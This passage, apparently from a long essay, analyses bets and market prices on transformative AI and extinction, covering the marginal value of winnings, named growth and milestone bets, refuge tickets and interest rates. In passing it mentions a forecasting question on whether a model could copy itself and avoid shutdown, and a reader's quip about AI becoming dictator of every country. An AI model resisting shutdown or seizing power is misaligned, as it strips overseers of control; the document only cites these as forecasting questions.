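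Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, built an economic model of this idea. When transformative AI arrives, it replaces all human workers, and each household receives a share of the AI labour in proportion to

k^λ

where k is the household's wealth on arrival and λ measures how much wealth counts. If λ is 0, everybody gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 2 it gets 21% more. Households that see this coming save more to get ahead of each other (which also affects interest rates), but because they all do it, nobody gains an advantage and everyone has spent less in the meantime. Maresca assumes the sharing rule and leaves open whether markets or politics would produce it.

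In this model, wealth earns its extra reward only if the household owns it by the day AI arrives. Winnings that arrive later miss that reward and can only be invested when productivity is already growing at 30% a year and money is getting easier to come by. The argument that capital will matter more is therefore a better reason to want money now than to want a bet that pays after the transformation.

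The two views are also partly compatible. Capital could take most of the world's income while an extra dollar did very little for people who already owned plenty of capital. For someone who had lost the salary they lived on, the same dollar could be worth far more than it is today. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* puts the chance of wages falling that low within 20 years at about 1 in 3, though people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. So the value of winning a bet after AI transforms the economy depends heavily on the winner's other wealth and income.

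### Odds when dollars differ in value

Let m be the marginal utility of money after fast growth, divided by its marginal utility in normal times. If m is 0.5, winning a dollar after fast growth helps a bettor half as much as losing a dollar in normal times hurts.

At odds of 4:1, a believer in fast growth risks $1 to win $4. They win with probability p, and each of the four dollars is then worth m. They lose with probability 1 − p, and the dollar they pay is worth 1. The bet is worth taking if

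4mp > 1 − p

which rearranges to

p > 1 / (1 + 4m).

If well-being rises with the logarithm of spending, m equals what the winner can spend in normal times divided by what they can spend after fast growth.

| Winner's spending, compared with normal times | m | Break-even probability at 4:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 11% |
| The same | 1 | 20% |
| Twice | 0.5 | 33% |
| Ten times | 0.1 | 71% |
| A hundred times | 0.01 | 96% |

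As m approaches zero, the break-even probability approaches 100%, as in an extinction bet without prepayment.

The sceptic, who pays $4 after fast growth and collects $1 otherwise, gains if p is below 1 / (1 + 4m), where m is the sceptic's own value. A sceptic who expects fast growth to make everyone ten times richer should accept the bet even if they think it is 70% likely, because $4 would matter much less to them then. Offering 4:1 against fast growth therefore doesn't show that someone puts its probability below 20%.

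### The August 2026 growth bet

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* gives 20% as the probability implied by its odds, which is correct if m is 1. MacAskill has bet $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen have each bet $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Ho stands to lose $200,000 or gain $50,000.

The value of m depends mostly on how rich people will be when the money changes hands. The bet settles as soon as official figures show the first qualifying quarter. By then 15% growth will have only just begun, so $40,000 would probably still matter to most people. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, calculate that even at 16.6% growth a year, people would take 15 years to become ten times as rich and 30 years to become a hundred times as rich.

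Suppose output per person grows at 2% a year until one year it jumps by 15%. The winner collects when people are about 13% richer than they would have been after another ordinary year. If the winner's spending follows the average, m is 0.89 and the break-even probability is 22%. If growth instead rose gradually, with yearly rates of 3%, 5%, 8%, 11%, 14% and then 15%, people would be about 50% richer at settlement than after six years at 2%. That would lower m to 0.66 and raise the break-even probability to 27%.

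Even an economy that doubled every year would trigger payment quickly, because it would grow by 19% in its first quarter. The winner could then spend the winnings before becoming very rich. For someone whose spending follows the average, a value of m between about 0.65 and 0.9 therefore seems plausible.

The average could be misleading, though, because m could vary widely between bettors. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Growth reaches 15% a year, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. At that share, total pay would fall unless output rose by at least a third. A bettor who lost a job in this scenario could have an m of 2 or more, which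 would make betting on fast growth sensible insurance. A bettor with a large holding in a successful AI company might have an m of 0.2 and need a 56% chance of fast growth to break even.

MacAskill's m is harder to estimate because he won't receive cash. If he wins, Moll will give the $40,000 to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety, AI governance or reducing existential risk. Such a charity might need money most during explosive growth, or the growth might come after the important decisions have been made. In the forum debate about money after AGI, one user roughly estimated that a donation to AI safety before the outcome was locked in could do 100 times as much good as the same money saved for afterwards. If that ratio was right and the lock-in came before settlement, m would be about 0.01, and MacAskill would need to be 96% sure of fast growth. Early settlement makes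 it less likely that the lock-in would come first.

If someone accepts the believer's side for the expected gain, the formula also implies that their m is more than (1 − p) / 4p. This minimum is 0.58 at p = 30% and 0.25 at p = 50%. The agreement doesn't include the probability MacAskill gives to fast growth, so we can't infer his m from his acceptance.

Moll wins in every other case, including an AI disaster that shrinks the economy but leaves the statistics bureau operating. MacAskill would then owe $10,000 when money was scarce. A believer who takes that possibility seriously needs better odds, because losing a dollar in a depression hurts more than losing one in normal times.

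Moll and Imas think fast growth is possible in theory, but they argue that it requires several things to happen together, including rapid automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on whatever AI automates. They expect people to keep wanting things that machines can't fully supply, such as goods that need scarce physical inputs or human relationships. This demand would slow growth, but it would also give people something to spend money on, so a bettor's winnings might still be quite useful if growth took off anyway.

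*A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a Marginal Revolution post by the blogger known for calling a bet "a tax on bullshit", sides with Moll and holds that neither party was bluffing. If fast growth made Moll richer, losing the bet would be a lighter tax than the stake suggests, because he would owe the money when he could most easily afford it.

According to EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026), which reports the economist Arnold Kling's account of the terms, Dwarkesh Patel has since joined MacAskill's side of the bet and Robin Hanson has joined Moll's, and Moll's stake is $80,000 against $20,000. Wanting the money is consistent with Patel's views in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, which he co-wrote, since anyone who expects patient investors to end up owning almost everything should be glad of $40,000 to invest.

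### Feast, famine and the value of winning

Karnofsky wins his bet with Caplan if world output either quadruples or halves. He risks $1,000 to win $5,000, so his break-even probability would be 17% if money were equally useful in every case. But money would be worth a very different amount to him if output quadrupled than if it halved.

Suppose output would double by 2044 in normal times and each person's spending changes in proportion to output. If output quadruples instead, people spend twice as much as in normal times, so m is 0.5. If it halves, they spend a quarter as much, so m is 4. Karnofsky would need a probability above 29% if he expected only the boom, but 5% would be enough if he expected only the crash. If he thought both were equally likely, the average m would be 2.25 and he would break even at about 8%.

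This makes the bet look like an excellent deal for Karnofsky, provided he can collect. Under the terms Caplan sets out, the loser must pay within three months of a clear result, but nobody owes anything if either man dies or becomes incapacitated first. A backup judge would then only name the winner. A catastrophe bad enough to halve world output could easily kill one of them, so Karnofsky might not be paid in the very disaster the bet insures him against.

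Caplan's promise to count unofficial production creates another odd case. Karnofsky gave the example of misaligned AI systems that produce huge amounts of goods for their own purposes, without helping or attacking people. World output, as the bet counts it, could quadruple while everyone's life stayed the same. Karnofsky would then win the bet, and $5,000 would still be as useful to him as before.

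### Dollars, gold or shares

Both of these bets index the stakes to consumer prices, but indexing doesn't help a winner who has become so rich that the winnings no longer matter. If abundance cut prices in half, Moll would owe $20,000 instead of $40,000. The smaller sum would buy the same goods, but those goods might mean much less to people who already had ten times as many.

Using gold, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2007, would make the bet partly one on the price of gold.

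A third option is to set the stakes in shares. *Explosive Growth Bet* describes a wager between Caplan and Matthew Barnett, which Barnett wins if world output rises at least 30% above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Caplan would then owe him the value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 on 27 July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett would owe Caplan the value of $500 invested on the same day. Caplan explained that if Barnett was right, $2,000 in ordinary money would be "a trivial sum in 2043". Barnett already had a similar bet with Ted Sanders, for the value of $4,000 against $1,000 in an index fund, which he could also win if the world's energy use jumped by 30%.

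If fast growth makes the shares worth g times what they would have been worth in normal times, after inflation, the believer's condition becomes

p > 1 / (1 + 4gm).

When people are ten times richer, m is 0.1. If shares are also worth ten times as much, g × m is 1 and the break-even probability returns to 20%. If shares are worth only three times as much, the break-even probability is 45%. If a government has confiscated all shares, g is zero and there is no point in betting.

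Shares are the best of these units for someone who expects capital to replace wages as the main source of income, but an index fund might miss the companies that capture most of the gains. The sceptic would also owe much more after a boom, though they could prepare by buying the shares when they make the bet and holding them until settlement.

Hanson's bet with Fox uses shares too. Each man has staked whatever $3,000 in S&P 500-like funds will be worth when the bet settles. That will happen when non-biological minds of at least human level control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Hanson wins if most of that power belongs to AI based on copies of human brains, and Fox wins otherwise.

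This bet largely avoids the problem with m, because both outcomes come after the transformation. If money has lost 99% of its usefulness by then, the loss affects the winner and the loser equally, so each man should still bet if he thinks he has a better than even chance of winning. But neither would have much at stake. One reader called a cash bet on such an event "super boring" and would have preferred to play for a genetically engineered winged unicorn.

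The two men will tolerate modest ambiguity, but they would call the bet off if, for instance, nobody could tell which devices controlled which others. In effect, each is betting on which kind of AI comes first in futures where that question still has a clear answer.

### Paying the believer in fast growth first

None of these growth bets includes a prepayment. Moll could have paid MacAskill in advance on terms that left the gains and losses in dollars the same, ignoring interest:

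| | The actual bet | A prepaid version |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Nothing | Moll pays $40,000 |
| Fast growth arrives | Moll pays $40,000 | Nothing |
| No fast growth by the end of 2033 | MacAskill pays $10,000 | MacAskill repays $50,000 |

At a real interest rate of 2%, the repayment would have to be about $58,000 to keep the break-even probability at 20%.

A believer who spends the $40,000 straight away gets its full value. They owe nothing after fast growth, so m disappears from the calculation, and they expect to gain if they put the chance of fast growth above 20%. Someone who expects to be ten times richer would otherwise have to put it above 71%. Spending early also works if AI brings down the courts or a government seizes everyone's savings, because the money is already spent.

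A believer who saves the $40,000 gains nothing from receiving it early. After fast growth, they have $40,000 at its reduced value, just as if Moll had paid them then. Without fast growth, they return the $40,000 plus another $10,000. The break-even probability is again 1 / (1 + 4m). So prepayment helps someone in Ed's position much more than someone in Clara's.

Prepayment makes the bet worse for someone whose job AI is likely to take. The ordinary bet pays out when money is most useful to them, and if m is 2, it breaks even at a probability of 11%. If they are paid in advance and spend the winnings in 2026, the break-even probability rises to 20%, and none of the winnings are left for the years without a salary.

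The sceptic also takes on more risk. If MacAskill defaulted on the actual bet, Moll would lose the $10,000 he had won, whereas a default in the prepaid version would leave Moll $40,000 poorer than when he started. At zero interest, Moll would expect to come out ahead only if he thought the chance of default was below 20%.

The prepaid version cancels the believer's debt after fast growth, like the clause Yudkowsky wanted in 2007 for a good AI transition. One reader saw no need for the clause, since repaying a loan after such a transition would be a negligible sacrifice. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to use the market to estimate when any such transition would come, including a good one. That works only if a good transition cancels the debt, as extinction would.

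Financially, the reader was right about anyone who shares in the abundance. If their m is 0.01, repaying $50,000 is about as bad as losing $500 in normal times. But for someone whose wages have disappeared and whose m is 2, the same repayment is as bad as losing $100,000 in normal times, so the clause would be well worth having.

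## Bets that settle before the end

The growth bet between MacAskill and Moll needs no prepayment because it should settle while both sides can still use the money. Two people who disagree about extinction could similarly bet on an event that would come while money is still useful, such as a new AI capability or a new law. They have to disagree about how likely the event is. It also has to be evidence about whether the world will end, and this condition is the hardest to meet.

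### Milestones in AI progress

In April 2022, a LessWrong post claimed that there was more than a 30% chance that AI was three to seven years from being extremely dangerous. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 against this view. (Barnett is the same person who later bet on growth with Caplan.)

They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by the deadline. Four were test results: over 80% on every subject in a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, over 90% on a set of competition maths problems called MATH, over 80% on a set of hard programming problems, and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run costing $1 billion, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed, and a Tesla that made less than one major mistake per 100,000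 miles.

They offered even money for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For 2030, the other side had to risk $3 to win $1. To break even, a believer in rapid progress would need a 50% chance of winning the first bet and a 75% chance of winning the second. Two people accepted, one for each deadline.

One reader roughly agreed with the original post but wouldn't have taken the bet, because someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance needn't give these milestones 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so that person should think them much more likely than 30%. Another reader objected that dangerous AI might not have to meet the milestones first, since an AI might become dictator of every country on Earth without being able to wash dishes.

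Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, both more than two years before the earlier deadline. Barnett was shocked by how badly he had chosen the milestones. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, but when he looked through the problems himself, he estimated that about 80% were simple plug-and-chug exercises.

A reader then argued that Barnett, having lost the bet, should accept the claim he had bet against and expect dangerous AI between 2025 and 2029. Barnett disagreed. His median date for AI that radically transforms human life had moved from about 2070 to 2047 over two years, but he thought regulation or war could still hold back very impressive software.

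### How a milestone can miss the main disagreement

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist bet on whether AI will be able to do most office work by 2032. They nearly agree on how likely this is, but disagree about what would follow.

| | Pessimist | Optimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone | 80% | 70% |
| Chance of doom if the milestone happens | 90% | 1% |
| Chance of the milestone followed by doom | 72% | 0.7% |

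At a break-even probability of 75%, the pessimist risks $75 to win $25, and each side expects to gain $5. These expected gains come entirely from the ten-point gap in the first row. If both had put the milestone at 75%, they would have had no reason to bet on it, even though their estimates of doom would still have been 67.5% and 0.75%.

If the milestone happens, the pessimist collects $25 and the two bettors' estimates move further apart, to 90% and 1%. If it doesn't, and neither bettor sees another way the world could end, both estimates fall to zero. So the bet can end the argument only if the milestone doesn't happen, which both think is unlikely.

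The bet may also pay the pessimist too late. If doom would follow the milestone before they could spend the $25, they could use it in only one case out of ten, so it would be worth $2.50 to them on average. They would then have to be 97% sure of the milestone to break even. This problem goes away if several years pass between the milestone and the end.

Sometimes the two sides agree about the milestone. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). By the end, the median worried participant gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave it 0.12%. Yet the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work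 by 2100, slightly above the worried group's 88%, so the sceptics would have taken the side of rapid progress in a bet on that milestone.

The participants spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change their minds about catastrophe. For the median pair of a sceptic and a worried participant, who were 22.7 percentage points apart, one of the best questions would narrow the gap by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5%. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities didn't seem to be strong, which is discouraging for milestones like Barnett's.

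Better questions can make these bets more informative. *Conditional Trees*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, found that questions for 2030 drawn from structured interviews with experts were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. That result comes from only eight superforecasters, and the popular questions were so uninformative that the better ones may still reveal little.

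*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* shows how two people with very different expectations can end up betting on a modest difference in probability. In early 2022, the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of AI winning gold at the maths olympiad by 2025 at under 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. They bet for credit instead of money. If Yudkowsky won, he would get one "bit", which is the evidence an event provides when one person thought it twice as likely as the other did. If AI had failed, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because their probabilities of failure, 92% and 84%, were so close.

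Google and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Christiano had said beforehand that such a result might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. However, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far beyond any system. That year's choice of problems made the medal much less informative than either man could have known when they bet.

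Milestone bets can settle disagreements about how fast AI will advance. Whether AI will then kill everyone is a separate question, and participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues disagreed mostly about that and about how long extinction would take.

### Betting that governments will act

In 2026, a LessWrong user suggested that pessimists bet on the adoption of policies that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centres before 2030, a federal AI safety law, or a meaningful agreement with China on the most advanced AI. If the policy is adopted, the pessimist wins money and expects to live long enough to use it. Otherwise, they lose money they probably wouldn't have needed.

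Suppose a pessimist thinks the moratorium has a 10% chance of passing. They think they have an 80% chance of being able to use money after 2030 if it passes, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A contract that pays $1 if the moratorium passes costs 15 cents. In dollars, the pessimist's expected loss from buying it is 5 cents.

If the pessimist would otherwise save the 15 cents, they have a 26% chance of being able to use the money later (10% × 80% + 90% × 20%), so it is worth 3.9 cents to them. The contract is worth 8 cents to them (10% × 80% × $1). They should therefore be willing to pay up to 31 cents for the contract (8 cents ÷ 26%), about three times the 10% probability they give to the moratorium.

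A person who would otherwise spend the money today gives up 15 cents of spending for something worth 8 cents, so they should refuse. Prepayment usually gives the opposite result. Prepaid bets suit people like Ed, who want to spend more before the end and can't, while policy bets suit people like Clara, who have savings they may never get to use.

Another advantage is that anyone who thinks Congress won't pass a moratorium can take the other side of the bet, even if they have no opinion about doom. But this also means the bet doesn't test the disagreement about doom. The moratorium might pass because voters object to their electricity bills, and someone who doubts that AGI is coming has no particular reason to bet against it. A purchase at 20 cents doesn't show whether the buyer expects the law to pass or just expects to die if it doesn't.

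It also isn't always clear which side a pessimist should take. One reader pointed out that money for reducing the danger is worth little if excellent laws pass, because the problem is solved, or if no law comes close, because the cause is hopeless. It is worth most in between. The proposer had been thinking of money for ordinary spending, which makes the argument simpler, although good laws might also lead to safe superintelligence and enough abundance to make money unimportant.

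Another reader noted that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives the bettor an extra $100 reason to get it passed, but also offers everyone else a $100 bounty for blocking it. The bettor also can't give the staked $100 to the campaign. The bounty is harmless at such small stakes, but a pessimist who bets millions might be funding the opposition.

### Tickets to a refuge

Robin Hanson looked for something people could buy now that would keep its value until almost the end. In a talk at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes, he suggested tickets to a shelter. The University of Oxford has a recording of the talk, *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), and Hanson also described the idea in a blog post, *Refuge Markets*.

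His imaginary refuge is in a mine with years of food and power. Forty expert hunter-gatherers or subsistence farmers live there with ten technical experts and thirty amateurs, and the doors open every six months for supplies and new residents. A ticket reserves one of the amateur places for a particular period. If disaster looks more likely, the ticket's owner can sell it at a profit to someone more worried, long before anyone has to seal the doors.

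Ticket prices would also change with interest rates and general wealth. In a later post, *Compare Refuge, Resort*, Hanson therefore paired each refuge with a resort, which offers equally basic living without much protection. He imagined a cheap hotel near an airport with a shelter dug underneath. He cited a $2 million shelter that could keep 36 people alive for four years, which works out to just under $14,000 per person per year. He would measure danger by the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket.

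Suppose buyers see a one in 1,000 chance of disaster during their stay, and would value being inside the refuge when it came as much as 500 resort stays. A refuge ticket is then worth 1.5 resort tickets, or two if the risk doubles. But buyers who see a one in 500 risk and value being inside at 250 stays would also pay 1.5, so a change in the price is easier to interpret than its level.

Hanson mostly wanted to compare policies. He proposed tickets that are valid only if, for example, a government starts a programme to cool the climate, and others valid only if it doesn't. If a refuge ticket costs 1.5 resort tickets with the programme and two without it, traders think the programme makes disaster less likely.

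Fox pointed out that refuge tickets work only if the shelter helps, the owner has time to reach it, and people still honour tickets. Hanson's readers thought the last condition was the weakest. One doubted that anybody could claim a place ahead of a pregnant woman with a ticket bought five years earlier. Hanson replied that a substantial chance of getting in would be enough to make the prices useful, and that refusals would distort the comparison between policies only if they were more likely under one policy than the other.

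For AI doom, the first condition is a bigger problem. Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone, including people in mines. A refuge ticket would then be worth no more than a resort ticket, whether traders put extinction at 1% or 90%. The market could settle disagreements about pandemics and nuclear wars that some people survive, but Hanson accepted that someone would have to subsidise it, since ticket sales wouldn't cover the cost.

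Even for those disasters, *Futarchy, xrisks, and near misses* argues that people are very irrational about existential risks and that markets do little to correct this. People who overestimate a rare disaster lose money whenever a ticket expires unused, but those who underestimate it may go a lifetime without a loss.

### Paying for arguments and admissions

In the offers he posted as kokotajlod, Kokotajlo would have paid for conversations or a public admission that he had been right, because he didn't expect money to be useful to him after the point of no return. He recognized that the person he paid for an admission would also decide whether he had been right, and would have a reason to decide that he hadn't. Shah would probably have admitted it anyway, so Kokotajlo concluded that the offer worked best for people who would be honest only if they had made a bet, "perhaps a narrow band".

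The conversations were supposed to change the other person's mind sooner, or at least the audience's if they were held as public debates. Kokotajlo said he might pay Shah's top price, perhaps as part of his giving for the year. But Shah said he would probably talk for free once he was less busy, and he didn't expect the conversations to change either man's mind much. In his experience, people rarely behaved differently afterward, even when they said they had been persuaded.

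The study by Rosenberg and colleagues supports Shah's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and both groups could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants said they had moved for reasons other than the arguments. Paying for a conversation makes sense if one side hasn't heard the other's case, but these participants had heard it and still disagreed.

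### Betting on what people will think later

In *Tamay's Shortform* (Tamay, 2022), Besiroglu suggested settling long bets early by asking the bettors for their odds again. Two people bet on a distant event, and after five years each reports a new probability to an intermediary. If they agree to stop there, the money goes to the person whose original estimate was closer to the average of the new ones. To keep the reports honest, each must accept further bets at the probability they reported. Barnett and Besiroglu offered a version with two-year rounds for their milestone bet.

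Suppose two people make a $1,000 contract at 50%, and five years later they report probabilities of 60% and 30%. The average is 45%, so the contract's value has fallen from $500 to $450, and the sceptic collects the $50 difference.

The user MichaelStJules pointed out that one bettor could owe the other money even if neither had changed their mind. If the believer put the probability at 90% all along and the sceptic put it at 45%, the average of their honest reports is 67.5%, and the believer collects $175. Another user, Dagon, didn't see why an opponent whom you consider irrational would get closer to the truth about something nobody can test in the meantime.

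When the bet is about extinction, the rule that keeps people honest works only on the pessimist. If the pessimist exaggerates the risk, the optimist can make them bet on doom at those odds and collect if the world survives. But an optimist who privately thinks the risk is 20% can safely report 0.1%, because the pessimist could demand a bet on doom at those odds but would never collect on it. The procedure is better suited to events that leave both people alive.

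Fox discussed betting on how people will bet closer to the event. Someone had suggested settling his own disagreement with Hanson this way, by asking 20 younger people in 2040 which kind of AI they expected to come first. Such bets could also suit disagreements about doom, since Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. But winning such a bet only shows that someone predicted a group's opinion, and the whole group can be wrong.

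### Matching the bet to the disagreement

| If the two sides disagree about | They can bet on | But the result won't tell them |
|---|---|---|
| How fast AI will advance | Milestones | Whether advanced AI will kill people |
| Whether governments will act | Protective laws | Whether those laws were necessary |
| The risk of a disaster that some survive | Refuge tickets | The risk of one that nobody survives |
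| Whether the other side has a good argument | A change of mind after paid conversations | Who is right if neither moves |
| Where opinion is heading | Later odds or surveys | Whether that opinion is correct |

The pessimist, who puts the chance of doom after the milestone at 90%, and the optimist, who puts it at 1%, can't settle that difference with any of these bets. If they bet on it directly, the optimist still has to pay first.

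## What market prices say about the end of the world

An optimist who has to pay first is in the same position as anyone who buys a government bond. The buyer pays money today for a larger sum in ten or thirty years, and gains nothing if everyone is dead by then. Investors trade enormous amounts of these bonds, so bond prices might show what investors believe about the end of the world without anyone having to find a pessimist such as Yudkowsky to bet against. Most other market prices, including the odds on extinction itself, can't show this.

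### Why odds on a single date leave out the end

Andrews and Farboodi's result about assets that pay on the same date takes two lines to prove. As before, M is how much investors today value a unit of spending in a given future, and it is zero wherever money is worthless. Let q be the chance that M is above zero. Futures in which M is zero add nothing to an asset's price, so for two assets that pay Y and Z on the same date,

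price of Y / price of Z = E[M × Y] / E[M × Z]

= (q × E[M × Y | M > 0]) / (q × E[M × Z | M > 0])

The bar means "counting only the futures in which M is above zero". The two q's cancel, so the ratio doesn't depend on the chance that money will become worthless.

Suppose a bond pays $1 in January 2037, and a contract pays $1 on the same day if a Democrat won the 2036 US presidential election. Investors think a Democrat has a 50% chance of winning if the world still exists. For simplicity, we can ignore interest and assume a dollar is equally useful in every future where money works.

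| | If investors put the end at 20% | If investors put the end at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the bond | 80 cents | 40 cents |
| Price of the election contract | 40 cents | 20 cents |
| Contract as a share of the bond | 50% | 50% |

The election odds are the same in both columns, although the bond has lost half its price. The difference appears only when we compare the bond with a dollar today, and the price of a later dollar in today's dollars is an interest rate. Prepaid bets can also reflect the chance of the end because their two payments fall on different dates.

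The risk of extinction also affects the prices of ordinary bets on AI. Suppose traders see a 50% chance that AI will be able to run a large company by 2035, and they expect half of those futures to end in extinction before the bet is settled. A contract on that milestone should then trade at a third of the price of a comparable bond, because AI reaches the milestone in only a third of the futures with survivors. Someone who read the price as a forecast would think traders saw a 33% chance of the milestone instead of 50%.

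### Buying "yes" on extinction

A contract on extinction can still have a price that looks like a forecast. Suppose an exchange offers a ten-year contract in which a "yes" pays $1 if humanity dies out and a "no" pays $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so the buyer of the "yes" and the buyer of the "no" put in $1 between them, which the exchange holds until settlement.

The buyer of "no" could have bought a government bond instead. The ten-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.12% on 16 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). At that rate, 61 cents grows to $1 in ten years, so a sensible saver will pay at most 61 cents for "no". The chance of extinction does not affect this choice, just as it does not affect the survival side of a prepaid bet.

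Somebody else then has to pay 39 cents for "yes". The 39 cents is the cost of tying up a dollar for ten years, because the two traders have given the exchange an interest-free loan. A newspaper might report it as a 39% chance that humanity will die out, even if every trader thought extinction was impossible. If the exchange paid the traders a market rate on the dollar, or lent it back to them without interest, a "no" would be worth close to $1 and a "yes" close to nothing.

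With a year left, the same calculation gives a price of 95 cents for "no". That is close to the 96 cents traders paid for "no" in the Polymarket contract Gebele and Matthes studied, on whether Christ would return in 2025.

Some people would still buy "yes" for fun or to make a point. Others hope to resell it at a higher price, which is possible even if the danger hasn't changed. On an exchange where a "yes" and a "no" together can be cashed in for $1 at any time, people who own "no" and need their money early may buy "yes" to complete the pair. A trader who expects many of them to want cash, perhaps to bet on an election, can buy "yes" beforehand and sell it to them.

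The price of a "yes" contract might also rise because people become frightened. But the last owner gets nothing, so someone who buys at 10 cents is betting that somebody else will pay 12. At best, the price reflects how much traders expect other traders to fear the end of the world.

The Second Coming is a harder case because it isn't obvious what would happen to money. If people would still use dollars afterwards, a contract on it is an ordinary bet, and its price can reflect a probability once you adjust for the interest traders forgo while waiting. If they wouldn't, a "yes" payout would be worthless, so believers and atheists should both want to own "no".

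### Interest rates and two kinds of transformative AI

In *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed looking at long-term real interest rates instead. (The efficient market hypothesis, or EMH, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) They argued that the prospect of either extinction or explosive growth gives people less reason to save, because they expect to be dead before they can use their savings or so rich that they won't need them. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

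The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + h + γ × g

Here ρ is impatience, h is the yearly chance of extinction and g is the expected growth of spending per person. The last term, γ, measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. It equals 1 if well-being rises with the logarithm of spending.

The rule comes from comparing a dollar spent today with a dollar saved for a year. Saving gives you 1 + r dollars, but you have only a 1 − h chance of being alive to spend them. Each one is also worth less to you because you are impatient and will be richer. You are indifferent between spending and saving when

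(1 + r)(1 − h) = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ

and for small numbers this is close to the simple sum above.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the real interest rate is about 3%. Chow and colleagues calculated that if everyone knew growth was about to jump to 30%, the real rate would rise to 31%. Extinction risk also raises the rate. Growth of 7% with no danger gives a real rate of about 8%, and so does growth of 2% with a 5% yearly chance of extinction. You therefore can't tell from an interest rate which kind of transformative AI investors expect, but the rate should rise for either. Share prices are less useful, because hopes of growth may raise them while fear of extinction lowers them.

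The jump to 31% requires everyone to be certain. Suppose instead that the real rate would be 3% without AI, and that investors see a probability p that money will be worthless when a bond pays out in T years. The bond's price falls by the fraction p, and its yield (the yearly return to someone who buys it now and keeps it) becomes

1.03 / (1 − p)^(1/T) − 1.

This is the break-even formula for a prepaid bet, solved for the interest rate.

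| Chance that money is worthless when the bond pays | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 10.4% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 29.7% | 11.2% |

Explosive growth that leaves money nearly worthless gives almost the same results. A 10% chance that growth jumps to 30% after the first decade would also put the 30-year yield at about 3.4%.

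A one in four chance of the world ending within 30 years would add only a percentage point to the 30-year yield, and an increase that small could easily have other causes. The same chance within ten years would double the ten-year yield, which would be hard to miss.

### Whether people save the way the rule predicts

The evidence linking real interest rates to growth is better than the evidence linking them to extinction risk. Chow and colleagues compared the yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The periods overlap and the four economies move together, so there are fewer independent cases than the graphs appear to show. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) adds inflation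 forecasts from 89 countries and finds a similar link. The paper was still under revision in June 2026.

Nobody has a good historical record of extinction risk to compare with interest rates, so the evidence comes from how individuals behave when they expect to die sooner or live longer. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies also found that Americans who feared nuclear war saved less.

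These results seem to conflict with the research, mentioned in *You can't really bet on doom*, in which dying people hardly changed their spending, possibly because a 20-year-old with the Huntington's gene has decades of decisions left to change, while someone with months to live has very few. The 20-year-old is probably the better comparison for AI. But the studies only show that individuals respond to their own danger while everyone else goes on saving.

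AI could also push interest rates down. Someone who fears a depression, rather than extinction, has more reason to save. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a newer paper by Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% but the safe interest rate falls to almost zero. According to Andrews and Farboodi, AI in that model enriches people who own risky assets, while the people who buy safe bonds may become poorer, so they want to save.

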